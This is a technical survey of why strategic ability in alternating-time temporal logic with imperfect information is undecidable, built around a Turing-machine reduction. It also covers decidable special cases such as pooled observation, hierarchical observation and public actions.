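The histories allowed by a fixed joint strategy that avoids err form a tree, with start at level 0 and the histories of n steps at level n. By level n, agent 3 may have left after any number of signals from 0 to n − 1, or may still be at the nth signal, so the level has n + 1 nodes. The chain therefore gets one link longer at every step. Even so, neither agent ever considers more than two of these histories possible, so the individual knowledge sets stay small.

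### The rules of the game

Agents 1 and 2 can each idle, take an action called "begin", or announce a move of the machine. An announcement has the form (q,q′,R) or (q,q′,L), meaning that the machine goes from state q to q′ and moves right or left. All these actions are available to both agents in every state, so the choice of actions gives nothing away. In start, start′, gen and tr, both agents must idle. The safe combinations elsewhere are:

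| State | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| edge | idle | begin | edge′ |
| edge′ | idle | idle | edge′ |
| cell(a) | idle | idle | cell(a) |
| cell(B) | idle | begin | head(q₀,B) |
| cell(a) | idle | (q,q′,R) | head(q′,a) |
| cell(a) | (q,q′,L) | idle | head(q′,a) |
| head(q,a), if δ(q,a) = (q′,a′,R) | (q,q′,R) | idle | cell(a′) |
| head(q,a), if δ(q,a) = (q′,a′,L) | idle | (q,q′,L) | cell(a′) |
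| sep | idle | idle | sep |
| sep | (q,q′,R) | idle | pass(q,q′,R) |
| sep | idle | (q,q′,L) | pass(q,q′,L) |
| pass(q,q′,R) | idle | (q,q′,R) | sep |
| pass(q,q′,L) | (q,q′,L) | idle | sep |

Every other combination leads to err. This table differs in two places from the list of rules in a preprint of the paper. That list keeps the old state q when a cell receives the head, and it assigns the left move at head(q,a) to agent 1, but the preprint's worked examples and its definition of the strategies require the versions given here.

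Suppose the machine moves right from cell i. Agent 1 must announce the move there, because any other action leads to err. It cannot tell cell i from separator i, so it makes the same announcement at the separator, which leads to a pass state. On the next step, agent 2 must repeat the announcement at separator i. It cannot tell that separator from cell i + 1, so it announces the move in that cell too, and the head appears there without any communication between the agents.

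For a left move, the agents swap roles. Agent 2 announces the move first, because it is the agent that cannot distinguish cell i from the separator to its left. Agent 1 then passes the move on from that separator to cell i − 1. In both directions, one step of the machine takes two steps of the game.

### Two machine steps, node by node

The first three steps of the game set up the initial configuration. Both agents must idle at levels 0 and 1, so level 2 consists of edge, cell(B) and tr. Agent 2 must play "begin" in edge. It cannot tell the border from cell 1, so it plays "begin" in cell(B) too, where agent 1 idles. Level 3 then consists of edge′, head(q₀,B), sep and gen. Reading only the cells gives q₀ B.

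Suppose that the machine's first rule is δ(q₀,B) = (q₁,a,R). The step from q₀ B to a q₁ B then takes the game from level 3 to level 5:

| Branch | Level 3 | Agents 1 and 2 play | Level 4 | Agents 1 and 2 play | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| border | edge′ | idle, idle | edge′ | idle, idle | edge′ |
| cell 1 | head(q₀,B) | (q₀,q₁,R), idle | cell(a) | idle, idle | cell(a) |
| separator 1 | sep | (q₀,q₁,R), idle | pass(q₀,q₁,R) | idle, (q₀,q₁,R) | sep |
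| cell 2 | gen | idle, idle | cell(B) | idle, (q₀,q₁,R) | head(q₁,B) |
| separator 2 | – | – | tr | idle, idle | sep |
| cell 3 | – | – | – | – | gen |

At level 3, the four nodes leave the agents no freedom:

- In edge′, both must idle.
- In head(q₀,B), agent 1 must announce (q₀,q₁,R) and agent 2 must idle. The cell's next state is cell(a), because the machine writes a.
- In sep, agent 1 makes the same announcement because it cannot tell this branch from cell 1. Agent 2 idles because it cannot tell this branch from the one in gen, where only idling is safe.
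- In gen, both idle, and agent 3's two options lead to cell(B) and tr.

At level 4, the pass state determines what happens:

- In edge′, both idle.
- In cell(a), agent 1 idles because it cannot tell this branch from separator 1, where it must idle. Agent 2 idles because it cannot tell this branch from the border.
- In pass(q₀,q₁,R), agent 2 must announce (q₀,q₁,R), which returns the separator to sep.
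- In cell(B), agent 2 makes the same announcement, because it cannot tell this branch from separator 1. Agent 1 idles, because it cannot tell this branch from the one in tr. The next state is head(q₁,B).
- In tr, both idle, and agent 3 either leaves for sep or goes on to gen.

The cells at level 5 therefore spell a q₁ B, as required.

If the next rule is δ(q₁,B) = (q₂,b,L), the machine goes from a q₁ B to q₂ a b. Agent 2 must now announce (q₁,q₂,L) at cell 2, and it does the same at separator 1, which looks identical to it. Level 6 is

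edge′, cell(a), pass(q₁,q₂,L), cell(b), sep, cell(B), tr.

Agent 1 must now repeat the announcement at separator 1. It confuses that separator with cell 1, where the announcement changes cell(a) to head(q₂,a). Level 7 is

edge′, head(q₂,a), sep, cell(b), sep, cell(B), sep, gen,

which spells q₂ a b followed by a blank.

### A safe team forces the machine to run for ever

The first half of the proof shows that if some joint strategy keeps ok true in every outcome, then M never halts. We claim that, under any such strategy, level 2j + 1 encodes M's configuration after j − 1 steps, for every j ≥ 1. The level starts with edge′, ends with gen, and has j cells in between. Exactly one cell has the head, and each cell is followed by a separator in state sep. We have already seen this for j = 1.

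Assume that it holds for some j. The table of rules limits each agent's safe actions, depending on the state:

- In a cell without the head, agent 1 can only idle or announce a left move, and agent 2 can only idle, begin or announce a right move.
- In sep, agent 1 can only idle or announce a right move, and agent 2 can only idle or announce a left move.
- In edge′, gen and tr, both can only idle.

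Agent 1 cannot tell a cell from the separator to its right, and agent 2 cannot tell a separator from the cell to its right. In each pair, idling is the only action that is safe in both branches. The same holds for a pair that contains edge′, gen or tr. So an agent can do something other than idle only if one of the two branches it cannot tell apart contains the head or a pass state, and without a head, nothing on the tape would change.

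Suppose that at level 2j + 1 the machine is in state q with its head on cell h, reading a. There are three cases.

Suppose M moves right, with δ(q,a) = (q′,a′,R). Agent 1 must announce (q,q′,R) at cell h, and so also at separator h. Agent 2 idles at cell h because the rules require it. It also idles at separator h, because it cannot tell this branch from cell h + 1, or from gen if cell h is the last cell, and only idling is safe there. Cell h therefore becomes cell(a′) and separator h becomes pass(q,q′,R). At level 2j + 2, agent 2 must announce (q,q′,R) at separator h, and so also at cell h + 1. That cell exists even if the head was on the last cell, because agent 3's latest choice added a blank one. Agent 1 idles at cell h + 1, because it cannot tell this branch from the next separator or from tr. The head therefore appears on cell h + 1 in state q′, and separator h returns to sep.

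**M moves left, with δ(q,a) = (q′,a′,L).** If h > 1, agent 2 announces (q,q′,L) at cell h and separator h − 1, and agent 1 idles in both places. Then agent 1 announces the move at separator h − 1 and cell h − 1, and agent 2 idles at cell h − 1, where the head appears in state q′. If h = 1, agent 2 would need to announce the move at cell 1 and idle at the border. Agent 2 cannot tell cell 1 from the border, so one of the two branches must lead to err, and this case cannot occur under a safe strategy.

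If M has no rule for q and a, every combination of actions in head(q,a) leads to err, so a safe strategy never reaches head(q,a) either.

In the first two cases, all other branches do not change, except for the new cell and separator at the right-hand end. Level 2j + 3 therefore encodes M's next configuration, which completes the induction. M halts only if it has no rule or tries to move off the left end of the tape, and neither can happen. So if the team can stay safe, M never halts.

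The argument also shows that if M halts after t steps, the team can stay safe up to level 2t + 3, but every team strategy has an outcome that reaches err by level 2t + 4. For example, if M halts immediately, the team fails at level 4.

### If the machine never halts, the team can stay safe

For the converse, assume M never halts. Each agent knows how many steps the game has lasted and how many signals it has seen, and this is enough to define a strategy. After 2t + 3 steps of the game, the machine has made t steps. An agent can simulate those steps from the blank tape to find out that the head is now on cell h, and that the next move takes the machine from state q to q′. The agents then play as follows:

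| Time in the game | If M's next move is right | If M's next move is left |
|---|---|---|
| 2t + 3 | agent 1 announces (q,q′,R) if it has seen h signals | agent 2 announces (q,q′,L) if it has seen h − 1 signals |
| 2t + 4 | agent 2 announces (q,q′,R) if it has seen h signals | agent 1 announces (q,q′,L) if it has seen h − 1 signals |

Agent 2 also plays "begin" at time 2 if it has seen no signals. In all other cases the agents idle. Both strategies are uniform because each depends only on the time and the signals its agent has seen.

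Comparing the strategies with the table of branches shows that they are safe. Agent 1 has seen h signals in exactly two branches, cell h and separator h, which are the ones where it must announce a right move. Agent 2 has seen h signals in separator h and cell h + 1, where it must repeat the announcement one step later. For a left move, agent 2 has seen h − 1 signals in separator h − 1 and cell h, and agent 1 has seen h − 1 signals in cell h − 1 and separator h − 1. M never moves left from the first cell, so h is at least 2 here and agent 2 never announces a move at the border.

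We also need to check the last branch of each level, where agent 3 is still in a signal state and agents 1 and 2 must both idle. At time 2t + 3, that branch is in gen, and agents 1 and 2 have seen t + 2 and t + 1 signals, respectively. At time 2t + 4, it is in tr, and both have seen t + 2. The head starts on cell 1 and has moved at most t times, so h is at most t + 1. The signal counts that require an announcement are therefore always too low to include the last branch. By induction, each level has the form described in the first half of the proof, and err never occurs. This proves the equivalence and therefore the undecidability.

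### What the proof does without

The formula ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩G ok contains a single ability statement, and its goal is only to avoid one state forever. The problem is therefore undecidable even for ATL without nested ability statements, and the proof does not need the richer goals of ATL*. The team has two members and faces one opponent, who makes at most one binary choice per step.

Dima and Ţiplea point out that the agents' strategies in the proof are primitive recursive, so the proof doesn't need strategies that are hard to compute either. A program can compute such strategies using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they begin. Here, the program simulates M for a number of steps that it can read off from the time.

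For any machine, we can write down this strategy and have the agents idle once the simulation has halted. The first half of the proof showed that the rules force every choice of a safe team, so the team can stay safe if and only if this strategy works. No algorithm can determine in every case whether the strategy keeps the team safe for ever, even though it is the only possible candidate.

If M halts, we can discover this by running it, and so learn that the team must fail. But no algorithm can confirm, for every machine that runs for ever, that it never halts. Whether a team can keep a proposition true for ever is therefore not even semi-decidable.

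The construction needs both agents' observations to be limited. If each could see both signals, they could tell all the branches apart. Agent 2 would then play "begin" only in edge and idle in cell(B), no head would ever appear on the tape, and the team would be safe whatever M does. If only agent 1 could see both signals, agent 2 would still have to put the head on cell 1. But agent 1 could then announce the first right move at cell 1 and idle at separator 1, so the head would disappear, both agents could idle from then on, and the machine would never make a second step. The simulation needs links of both kinds because the chain breaks into short pieces if either kind is missing.

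For subjective ability, the construction must be adjusted so that both agents can recognise start. Otherwise they could not tell it from err, where neither signal is visible either, and no strategy can win from err. Giving start its own observation is enough, and it changes nothing else because every history in the proof begins at start.

*Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* (Vester, 2013) sketches a game in which Nature signals each of two agents at most once, either simultaneously or with agent 2 one step after agent 1. An agent that receives its signal after round n must recite the machine's nth configuration, symbol by symbol. If both receive it after round 1, they must recite the initial configuration. If they receive it together later, their recitations must be identical, and if agent 2 receives it one step later, it must recite the successor of agent 1's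 configuration. These rules form a chain across rounds, in which agent 1's recitation for round 1 determines agent 2's for round 2, which determines agent 1's for round 2, and so on. Each history in this game contains a whole configuration, whereas in Dima and Ţiplea's game it contains only one cell.

### Storing numbers in a chain

The uncertainty can also come from the network connecting the agents, rather than from signals that Nature sends to each agent separately. *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries* (Bollig, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) studies two processes that send each other messages over unreliable links. The task is to find a program for each process so that together they satisfy a temporal formula whatever the network does. This closely resembles the search for a joint strategy, although the messages can be arbitrarily long and contain everything the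 sender knows.

In each round, at least one of the two messages arrives, so there are three possibilities: only process 1's message arrives, both arrive, or only process 2's arrives. Process 2 cannot tell the first from the second, because in both cases it receives a message and doesn't know whether its own arrived. For the same reason, process 1 cannot tell the second from the third. Each history therefore has three continuations, which form a chain. These short chains join up because a process that receives nothing still cannot distinguish the histories it could not distinguish before. After r rounds, all 3ʳ possible histories of the network form a single chain.

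Bollig and colleagues use this chain to simulate a two-counter machine, which can increase or decrease each counter by 1 and test whether it is zero. Halting is undecidable for these machines too. A process has only finitely many possible outputs, so it cannot output a counter's value directly. Instead, the processes assign each history in the chain a weight of 0 or 1 for each counter, and a counter has the value c when a fraction 3⁻ᶜ of the histories have weight 1.

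Since the number of histories triples each round, the number with weight 1 must also triple to leave the counter unchanged, stay the same to increase it, and grow ninefold to decrease it. For example, if the counter is 0 after one round, all 3 histories have weight 1. If the machine then increases the counter, 3 of the 9 histories after the second round have weight 1. If it next decreases the counter, all 27 histories after the third round have weight 1.

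A temporal formula applies to one history at a time, so it cannot count weights along the chain. It can't check a ninefold increase in a single history either, because each history has only three continuations. The processes therefore pass a carry between 0 and 8 along the chain, as in addition by hand. For each history, the formula requires that

new weights + carry in = factor × old weight + carry out,

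where the factor is 1, 3 or 9, and the carry is zero at both ends of the chain. The carry out of one history is the carry into the next, because a single process outputs it and cannot tell the two histories apart. When we add up the equations for the whole chain, the carries cancel and leave exactly the required total.

The formula uses a similar method to check claims that a counter is zero. If the processes claim that it is zero, every history must have weight 1. If they claim that it is not, the first history in the chain must have weight 0. The formula can identify this history because process 1 has never received a message in it. The processes must also agree on the machine's control state in every history. Since neighbouring histories always look the same to one of the processes, the control state is the same along the whole chain. The processes can satisfy the resulting formula if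 and only if the machine never halts. Bollig and colleagues' proof of the undecidability theorem has been checked in the proof assistant Lean.

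## How far the undecidability reaches

The phenomenon behind Dima and Ţiplea's 2011 proof had already been known for more than thirty years. Van Den Bogaard (2016), in *Motifs de Flot d'Information dans les Jeux à Information Imparfaite*, traces it to Gary Peterson and John Reif, who studied games as a model of computation in 1979. An alternating Turing machine corresponds to a game between one player and Nature. Peterson and Reif gave that player a teammate with private information and showed that no algorithm can then tell whether the two have a joint strategy for reaching a given target.

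Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner encountered the problem in program design in 1990, when they asked whether an algorithm can find programs for several connected processes that together satisfy a specification, whatever input arrives. No algorithm can do this, even for two unconnected processes, each with its own input and output. In Walukiewicz's proof in *Synthesis with finite automata*, the environment sends each process some number of # symbols and then $ forever. A process that receives # i times must then write out the ith configuration of a Turing machine. The specification compares the outputs by the same rules as Vester's game, depending on whether the first $ reaches the two processes together or one step apart. Neither process sees the other's input, so the two can satisfy the specification only by writing out the machine's actual run.

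Alur and colleagues needed the result for a third model, their game structures, and relied on what Yannakakis had told them in 1997. Dima and Ţiplea remark that many authors repeated the claim although nobody had published a proof. The two older theorems made the claim very plausible, but they concern games with different rules.

### What a search can still confirm

An undecidable problem may still have an algorithm that can confirm one of the two answers, yes or no, whenever that answer is correct. For teams with perfect recall, the goal determines which answer can be confirmed.

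For a safety goal ⟨⟨C⟩⟩G p, an n-step plan is a joint strategy for team C that covers only the first n moves. It gives each member an action for every sequence of at most n observations, so there are finitely many such plans. A plan is safe if p holds throughout every n-step play that follows it. We claim that the team can keep p true forever if and only if it has a safe n-step plan for every n.

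The first n moves of a winning strategy form a safe n-step plan, which proves one direction. For the other, suppose there are safe plans of every length. Removing the last step of a safe plan leaves a safe plan, so the safe plans form an infinite tree in which each plan sits below the plan it extends by one step. Each plan has only finitely many one-step extensions, so by König's lemma the tree contains an infinite branch. The plans on this branch extend one another and together form a joint strategy. The strategy is uniform because every plan assigns actions to sequences of observations. It wins because any failure of p would occur after some finite number of steps n, and the n-step plan on the branch is safe.

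So if the team cannot keep p true, there is a number n for which no n-step plan is safe. An algorithm that tries all plans for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on will eventually find such an n. If the team can keep p true, the algorithm never stops. The search is also very slow. Two members with two actions and two possible observations each, starting from a known state, have 16,384 joint three-step plans and about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ five-step plans.

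Conversely, for a reachability goal, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F p, an algorithm can confirm every case of ability. The histories that follow a winning strategy and on which p has not yet held form a tree with finitely many branches at each node and no infinite path, so by König's lemma the tree is finite. The strategy therefore reaches p within some fixed number of steps N, whatever the others do. An algorithm that looks for an n-step plan that always reaches p, for each n in turn, will find one if the team has the ability. Since the problem is undecidable, no algorithm can confirm every case of inability.

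The same argument covers p U q. For X p, a search through the one-step plans always gives a yes or no answer. No computable function of the size of the game can bound the depth of the other searches, because an algorithm could then stop at the bound and decide an undecidable problem. In Dima and Ţiplea's game, the search ends by level 2t + 4 if the machine halts after t steps, so the search may have to go as deep as the number of steps the machine runs.

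### Strategies beyond any program

König's lemma guarantees an infinite branch but gives no method for finding it. To follow the branch, we would have to know which safe plans can be extended forever, and a plan may look good for a very long time before all its extensions fail. According to Van Den Bogaard, Janin (2007) proved in *On the (High) Undecidability of Distributed Synthesis Problems* that there are safety games that two players can win although no Turing machine can carry out a winning strategy. Such games must leave the team real choices, because when the rules force every move, as in Dima and Ţiplea's game, a program can find the right move by trying the alternatives until they fail.

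Goals such as GF p, which require p to hold infinitely often, are harder still, because neither the yes instances nor the no instances are semi-decidable. To show this, we change Pnueli and Rosner's game so that the players write out rows of a tiling instead of configurations. Suppose we have finitely many types of square tile, with rules about which may lie next to or above which. A player who receives i of the # symbols must write out row i, tile by tile. The game compares the two players' outputs as before, so all their rows must fit together into one tiling of a quarter of the plane. Any mistake leads to a state from which p never holds again. If there is no mistake, p holds only at a particular tile while the players write row 0, and holds all the time otherwise. The team can then achieve GF p exactly when there is a tiling that uses this tile infinitely often in its first row.

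David Harel showed in the 1980s that the existence of such a tiling is "highly undecidable". It remains undecidable even with an oracle for the halting problem, or with an oracle for the halting problem of machines that have such an oracle, and so on through any finite number of levels. But an ordinary halting oracle would be enough to decide G p and F p, because it could determine whether the searches above ever stop.

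### Finite memory and bounded memory

Real agents have limited memory, so we might require each member's strategy to run on a machine with finitely many memory states. This requirement doesn't change the problem for reachability goals, because a winning strategy needs only its first N steps, for some N, and a finite machine can store them.

Restricting the agents to finite memory does make a difference for safety goals, but Vester proved that the problem remains undecidable. In his game of signals and recited configurations, a machine that halts counts as staying in its last configuration forever. The team has a finite-memory winning strategy if and only if the machine repeats a configuration, which no algorithm can decide in general. If the machine does repeat one, its run loops and the agents only have to remember finitely many configurations. If it doesn't, they need infinitely many different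 recitations. An agent with k memory states has at most k recitations, because it sees nothing new after its signal and so its memory state at that moment determines everything it recites.

Restricting teams to finite memory also reverses which answer we can confirm. We can list all finite machines in order of size and check each combination, since the machines and a finite game together form a finite system. This search stops if the team can win with finite memory. For a safety goal, we could also run alongside it the earlier search for a depth at which every plan fails. One of the two searches will stop unless the team can win only with infinite memory. Such games must exist, because otherwise the two searches together would decide every safety game with perfect recall, and that problem is undecidable.

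| Goal | What an algorithm can confirm, with perfect recall | With finite memory |
|---|---|---|
| X p | ability and inability | ability and inability |
| F p, p U q | ability | ability |
| G p | inability | ability |
| GF p | neither | ability |

Model checking becomes decidable again if the number of memory states is bounded in advance. A machine with k memory states must specify an action and a next memory state for each combination of memory state and observation. With m actions and b observations, there are (km)^(kb) machines per agent, so an algorithm can try them all. For example, two memory states, two actions and three observations give 4,096 machines. Vester shows that the complexity is the same as for memoryless strategies, Δ₂ᵖ-complete for ATL and PSPACE-complete for ATL*, if the input size includes the value of k rather than just its number of digits.

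A team that cannot win with a given number of memory states may still win with one more. Vester describes a game in which a single agent wins only if it waits exactly k rounds and then goes, while every round after the first looks the same. The agent can do this with k memory states but not with k − 1. For teams, no computable function of the game's size gives a memory bound that is always large enough, even for reachability.

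We can also bound the length of a strategy's description. *The Impact of Strategies and Information in Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems* (Malvone, 2023) surveys "natural strategies", which are ordered lists of rules of the form "if this condition holds, take this action". In the version with recall, the conditions are regular expressions about what the agent has known so far. When the formula limits the total size of the rules, model checking is PSPACE-complete even with imperfect information.

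### Acting only on common knowledge

Much of the difficulty seems to come from members who act on private information that their partners have to guess. Diaconu and Dima (2012), in *Model-Checking Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Strategies Based on Common Knowledge is Undecidable*, study teams whose members never do this. Each member must make the same choice in any two histories linked by a chain in which each history and the next look the same to at least one member, who may differ from step to step. As a result, every member always knows what the others have done, and if Alice later reads the log of Bob's actions, she learns nothing about what he saw.

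The problem is still undecidable with perfect recall and a shared clock. In the proof, each agent has only one action, so there is only one strategy to consider. The team is then able to keep p true exactly when it is common knowledge that p will always hold. To check this, an algorithm must follow chains of histories in which some agent cannot tell each history from the next. Some histories encode a configuration of a Turing machine, and others encode a step between two configurations. Agent 1 cannot tell a configuration from the step that leaves it, and agent 2 cannot tell that step from the configuration it leads to. Deciding whether a chain connects the initial configuration to a halting one is therefore the halting problem.

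Van Den Bogaard reaches a similar conclusion with games in which two players make a single decision and cannot communicate. Nature picks a finite path through a graph while each player receives their own observations. At the end, both must say yes or no at the same moment, and they win if they agree and the answer is acceptable at the final state. Their answer must be the same along every chain of paths in which at least one player cannot tell each path from the next. Any winning strategy therefore rests on common knowledge, even if the definition does not require it. No algorithm can decide in general whether the players can win. If they cannot, a finite chain proves it by connecting a path where only "yes" is acceptable to one where only "no" is.

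### Separate goals for the members

The problem can be undecidable even when the specification does not compare the outputs of different processes. Pnueli and Rosner's specification does compare the outputs of two processes that cannot communicate. If each of these processes instead has a goal about only its own input and output, the problem splits into two single-process problems that an algorithm can solve. P. Madhusudan and P. S. Thiagarajan showed that such separate goals no longer guarantee decidability once the processes are connected.

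Walukiewicz explains one of their cases, in which a process P₁ sends messages to P₂ and P₃. After receiving i # symbols and a $, P₂ and P₃ must each output every further symbol one step before it arrives. They can do this only if the team agrees in advance, for every i, on the one word that P₁ may send at that point. P₁'s own goal requires it, on some inputs, to send P₂ and P₃ the same word after the same number of # symbols. On other inputs, it must send P₃ one more # and then the successor of the configuration it sends P₂. So the agreed words again have to be the successive configurations of a Turing machine, even though each goal mentions only one process's inputs and outputs.

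### Agents without a shared clock

The team in Dima and Ţiplea's proof relies throughout on knowing how many steps have passed, but agents in distributed software often have no common clock.

Program synthesis is decidable in fewer cases without a clock. Schewe and Finkbeiner (2006), in *Synthesis of Asynchronous Systems*, proved that the asynchronous problem is decidable if and only if at most one process is still unknown. With a clock, synthesis is also decidable for some arrangements of several unknown processes, such as pipelines and rings. Schewe (2010), in *Software Synthesis is Hard*, explains that the processes in those arrangements can be ranked by how much information they have, and that asynchronous scheduling destroys this ranking.

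Work on ATL has mostly relied on the synchronous proof. *Asynchronous Agents with Perfect Recall* (Gurov, Jamroga and colleagues, 2024) cites Dima and Ţiplea for undecidability, but its model is different. In it, an agent doesn't notice events that leave its local state unchanged, and its strategy cannot react when an observation repeats. The result still carries over, because a system in this model can imitate a clock.

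An event there may involve several agents, and it happens only if all of them allow it. We can turn each step of Dima and Ţiplea's game into a single event involving all three agents and labelled with their actions and the current state. Agents 1 and 2 each allow every event that contains their chosen action and fits what they observe. Agent 3 sees the state, so it allows only events with that state and its own action. Together, these choices leave exactly one possible event. If we also give each agent a local bit that flips at every event, no agent makes the same observation twice in a row, and the agents have the same information as in the original game.

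This imitation fails in models with causal memory, where processes that take part in the same event exchange all their information, so an event shared by all would leave no private information. *Asynchronous Games over Tree Architectures* (2012) proved that control problems of this kind are decidable when the connections between processes form a tree, and left the general case open. *Distributed Asynchronous Games With Causal Memory are Undecidable* (Gimbert, 2022) proved that the general case is undecidable, even when the goal is only to bring each process to an accepting state of its own. For Petri games, a related model in which the players are tokens moving through a network, *(Un)Decidability Bounds of the Synthesis Problem for Petri Games* (2023) showed that two system processes are enough for undecidability. With only one, the problem is solvable in exponential time.

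### A team with no one outside it

The problem becomes easy when the team includes every agent. The actions of all agents together determine the next state, so a joint strategy produces exactly one path from a single start state. The agents can also produce any path by agreeing on it beforehand and each counting steps to perform its part, without observing anything. The team therefore has the ability if and only if some path from the start state satisfies the goal, which ordinary model checking can determine.

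If agent 3 joins the team in Dima and Ţiplea's game, it can leave for the border at once. Agent 2 plays "begin" when it is due, everyone idles from then on, and err never occurs, whether or not the machine halts. With no one outside the team, a strategy produces only one path from each possible start state, even if the members are unsure which state they start in. An algorithm can track these paths together and record which of them each agent can tell apart. The chain of histories can grow without limit only if someone outside the team keeps making choices.

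## Teams whose abilities can still be decided

Simulating a Turing machine requires a chain of histories that grows without limit, in which each history and the next look the same to one team member but not to the other. If such chains cannot arise, an algorithm may still be able to decide what the team can do. We can prevent them by letting the members act on shared observations, or by accepting only systems whose structure limits how long the chains can grow.

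### Pooled observation

Dima, Enea and Guelev (2010), in *Model-Checking an Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Knowledge, Imperfect Information, Perfect Recall*, let the members of a coalition act on everything that any of them has observed. A strategy for C is then a single function that takes the coalition's combined observations so far and returns an action for each member. The coalition confuses two histories only if every member does:

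h ≈_C h′ if and only if h ≈ᵢ h′ for every i in C.

In the Turing machine game, each pair of neighbouring histories looks the same to only one of the two agents, so agents who pool their observations can tell the two histories apart. The coalition then behaves like one agent, and the single-agent subset construction applies to it.

Dima and colleagues imagine a "virtual supervisor" that receives the members' observations and tells each member only what to do next. If the members exchanged their observations instead, they would know more, which could change what they can achieve later in other coalitions.

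The two-agent relay shows how much pooling can change. Agent 1 sees the bit h at step 1 but can only wait, and agent 2 must name h at step 2 without ever seeing it.

The pooled coalition wins by having agent 2 name h, the bit that agent 1 saw. The real team cannot guarantee a win, because agent 2 has to give the same answer for both values of h. So ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩F win is true only when the agents pool their observations.

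Pooling can overestimate a team's abilities but never underestimate them. In any winning strategy for the real team, each member acts on its own observations, which are part of the pooled ones, so the pooled coalition can follow the same strategy with the same outcomes. Therefore, if the pooled coalition cannot force a goal, neither can the real team.

A "yes" for the pooled coalition doesn't show whether the real team can win. Suppose we change the relay so that agent 1 can switch on a lamp that agent 2 sees. The real team can now win if agent 1 lights the lamp exactly when h is 1, but the pooled check returns "yes" with or without the lamp. A "no" from the pooled check is reliable as long as the goal contains no further ability statements. If the goal says that some other team lacks an ability, the check can overestimate that team's abilities and wrongly return "no".

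Dima and colleagues give a more everyday example. Alice and Bob each learn at work whether their own task is short or long, and at most one of them gets a long one. Afterwards one of them must shop and the other must collect their child, but whoever has a long task finishes too late for the shops. If Alice has the long task, Bob must shop. Bob cannot tell this case from the one where both tasks are short, so he shops then too. By the same reasoning, Alice also shops when both tasks are short, and nobody collects the child. If they pooled their observations, they would always succeed.

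The pooled check works on every finite game structure, but the modeller has to judge whether the team's members can share what they see at every step. If they cannot communicate, the pooled answer is still correct when they all observe the same things, which an algorithm can check by comparing their relations ∼ᵢ.

### Hierarchical observation

A team has hierarchical observation if we can rank its members so that each sees at least as much as the next. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2017), in *Decidability results for ATL with imperfect information and perfect recall*, express this as a condition on pairs of states. Whenever agent i ranks above agent j,

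if s ∼ᵢ t, then s ∼ⱼ t.

An algorithm can test whether the definition holds in polynomial time by checking every pair of states for each pair of members. Checking an ability statement requires a ranking only of the members of its coalition. In the two-person relay, agent 1 ranks above agent 2. Alice and Bob have no ranking because each sees only their own task. The two agents in the Turing machine game also have no ranking, because each sees a signal that the other misses.

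With a ranking, any two histories that look the same to some member also look the same to the lowest-ranked member. A chain therefore stays within the set of histories that this member considers possible. That set may keep growing, but a finite amount of information about it is enough to plan the team's next actions.

Suppose agent 1 ranks above agent 2 and the team wants to keep p true. Agent 1 sees everything agent 2 sees, so once they have agreed on a strategy, it can work out what agent 2 will do next. Agent 2 does not know agent 1's knowledge set, but it can keep a list of all the knowledge sets agent 1 might have. The algorithm uses these lists as the positions of a perfect-information game, starting from a list that contains only {s}:

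1. At each list, the team chooses one action for agent 2 and, for each knowledge set on the list, one action for agent 1.
2. For each knowledge set, the algorithm collects the possible next states and splits them by what agent 1 observes. The results are agent 1's possible new knowledge sets.
3. The algorithm groups the new knowledge sets by what agent 2 observes. Each group is a possible next list, and the opponent chooses one.

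The team wins if p holds in every state of every knowledge set on every list it reaches. Agent 2 can carry out the strategy by keeping track of the list, and agent 1 can do so by keeping track of both the list and its own knowledge set.

For a reachability goal, the states must also record whether the goal has been met. In the two-person relay, agent 2's list at the last step consists of {b0} and {b1}. Agent 2 must take the same action for the whole list, so it names the wrong bit for one of them. The algorithm correctly returns that the team cannot win, although the pooled coalition can.

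A third member, ranked below agent 2, would require lists of agent 2's possible lists, so each further member can add another exponential. With three states that look the same to everyone, there can be 7 knowledge sets, 127 lists and about 1.7 × 10³⁸ lists of lists. If the number of members is fixed, so is the number of stacked exponentials. If the number of members is unlimited, the problem is nonelementary, and Berthon and colleagues note that this was already known for a single team goal.

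They also extend decidability from single ability statements to all of ATL*. Their algorithm handles nested statements in the standard way, from the innermost outwards. It works for any class of systems in which single statements are decidable, as long as a system stays in the class when play starts from a later state.

The members can also be ranked by what they know instead of what they currently see. Suppose agent 1 in the relay sees the bit only at the first step and agent 2 sees it only at the second. Neither sees more than the other overall, but agent 1 remembers the bit, so it always knows at least as much as agent 2. Berthon and colleagues show that model checking ATL* is decidable for such systems, even if the ranking changes during play.

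To test for a fixed ranking, we can run two copies of the system side by side and keep only pairs of histories that look the same to agent 1. Agent 1 always knows at least as much as agent 2 exactly when agent 2 can't tell any of these pairs apart either. If the ranking may change, we need three copies, because the condition fails when some history has two alternatives, one that only agent 1 confuses with it and one that only agent 2 confuses with it.

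There may even be periods without a ranking, as long as a ranking always returns. The known algorithm then covers only goals whose success all the agents can observe. It does not extend to nested ability statements, because the agents may be unable to observe where an inner statement is true.

### Public actions

Players in a card game usually have no ranking, because each sees a different hand. In many such games, however, everyone sees every move after the deal. Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues (2017), in *Verification of Multi-agent Systems with Imperfect Information and Public Actions*, study systems with this property. They require that for every agent i, all states s and t, and all combinations of actions α and β,

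if s ∼ᵢ t and α ≠ β, then i can tell o(s, α) from o(t, β).

An algorithm can check this condition in polynomial time if the model lists every state and transition. A modeller can guarantee that the condition holds by storing the latest combination of actions in the state and letting everyone observe that combination. The condition covers Nature's actions too, so a secret deal of cards has to be part of the starting state.

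If two histories look the same to an agent, they contain the same actions. The current state and the actions determine the next state, so the histories can differ only if they began in different states. A chain therefore contains at most one history for each possible starting state. If there are six possible deals, no chain has more than six histories, however long the game lasts.

We can thus describe a joint strategy by a tree with a branch for each public sequence of actions. Each node assigns every member one action for each possible starting state, and this action must be the same for starting states that the member cannot yet tell apart. Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues use automata to search for such a tree.

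They prove that, for a fixed number of agents, model checking ATL* on these systems is 2EXPTIME-complete. This is the same complexity as with perfect information, and it holds even if formulas can describe what agents know. They list the problem as nonelementary for coalitions that pool their observations. Their proof also shows that a team with a winning strategy always has one that needs only finite memory.

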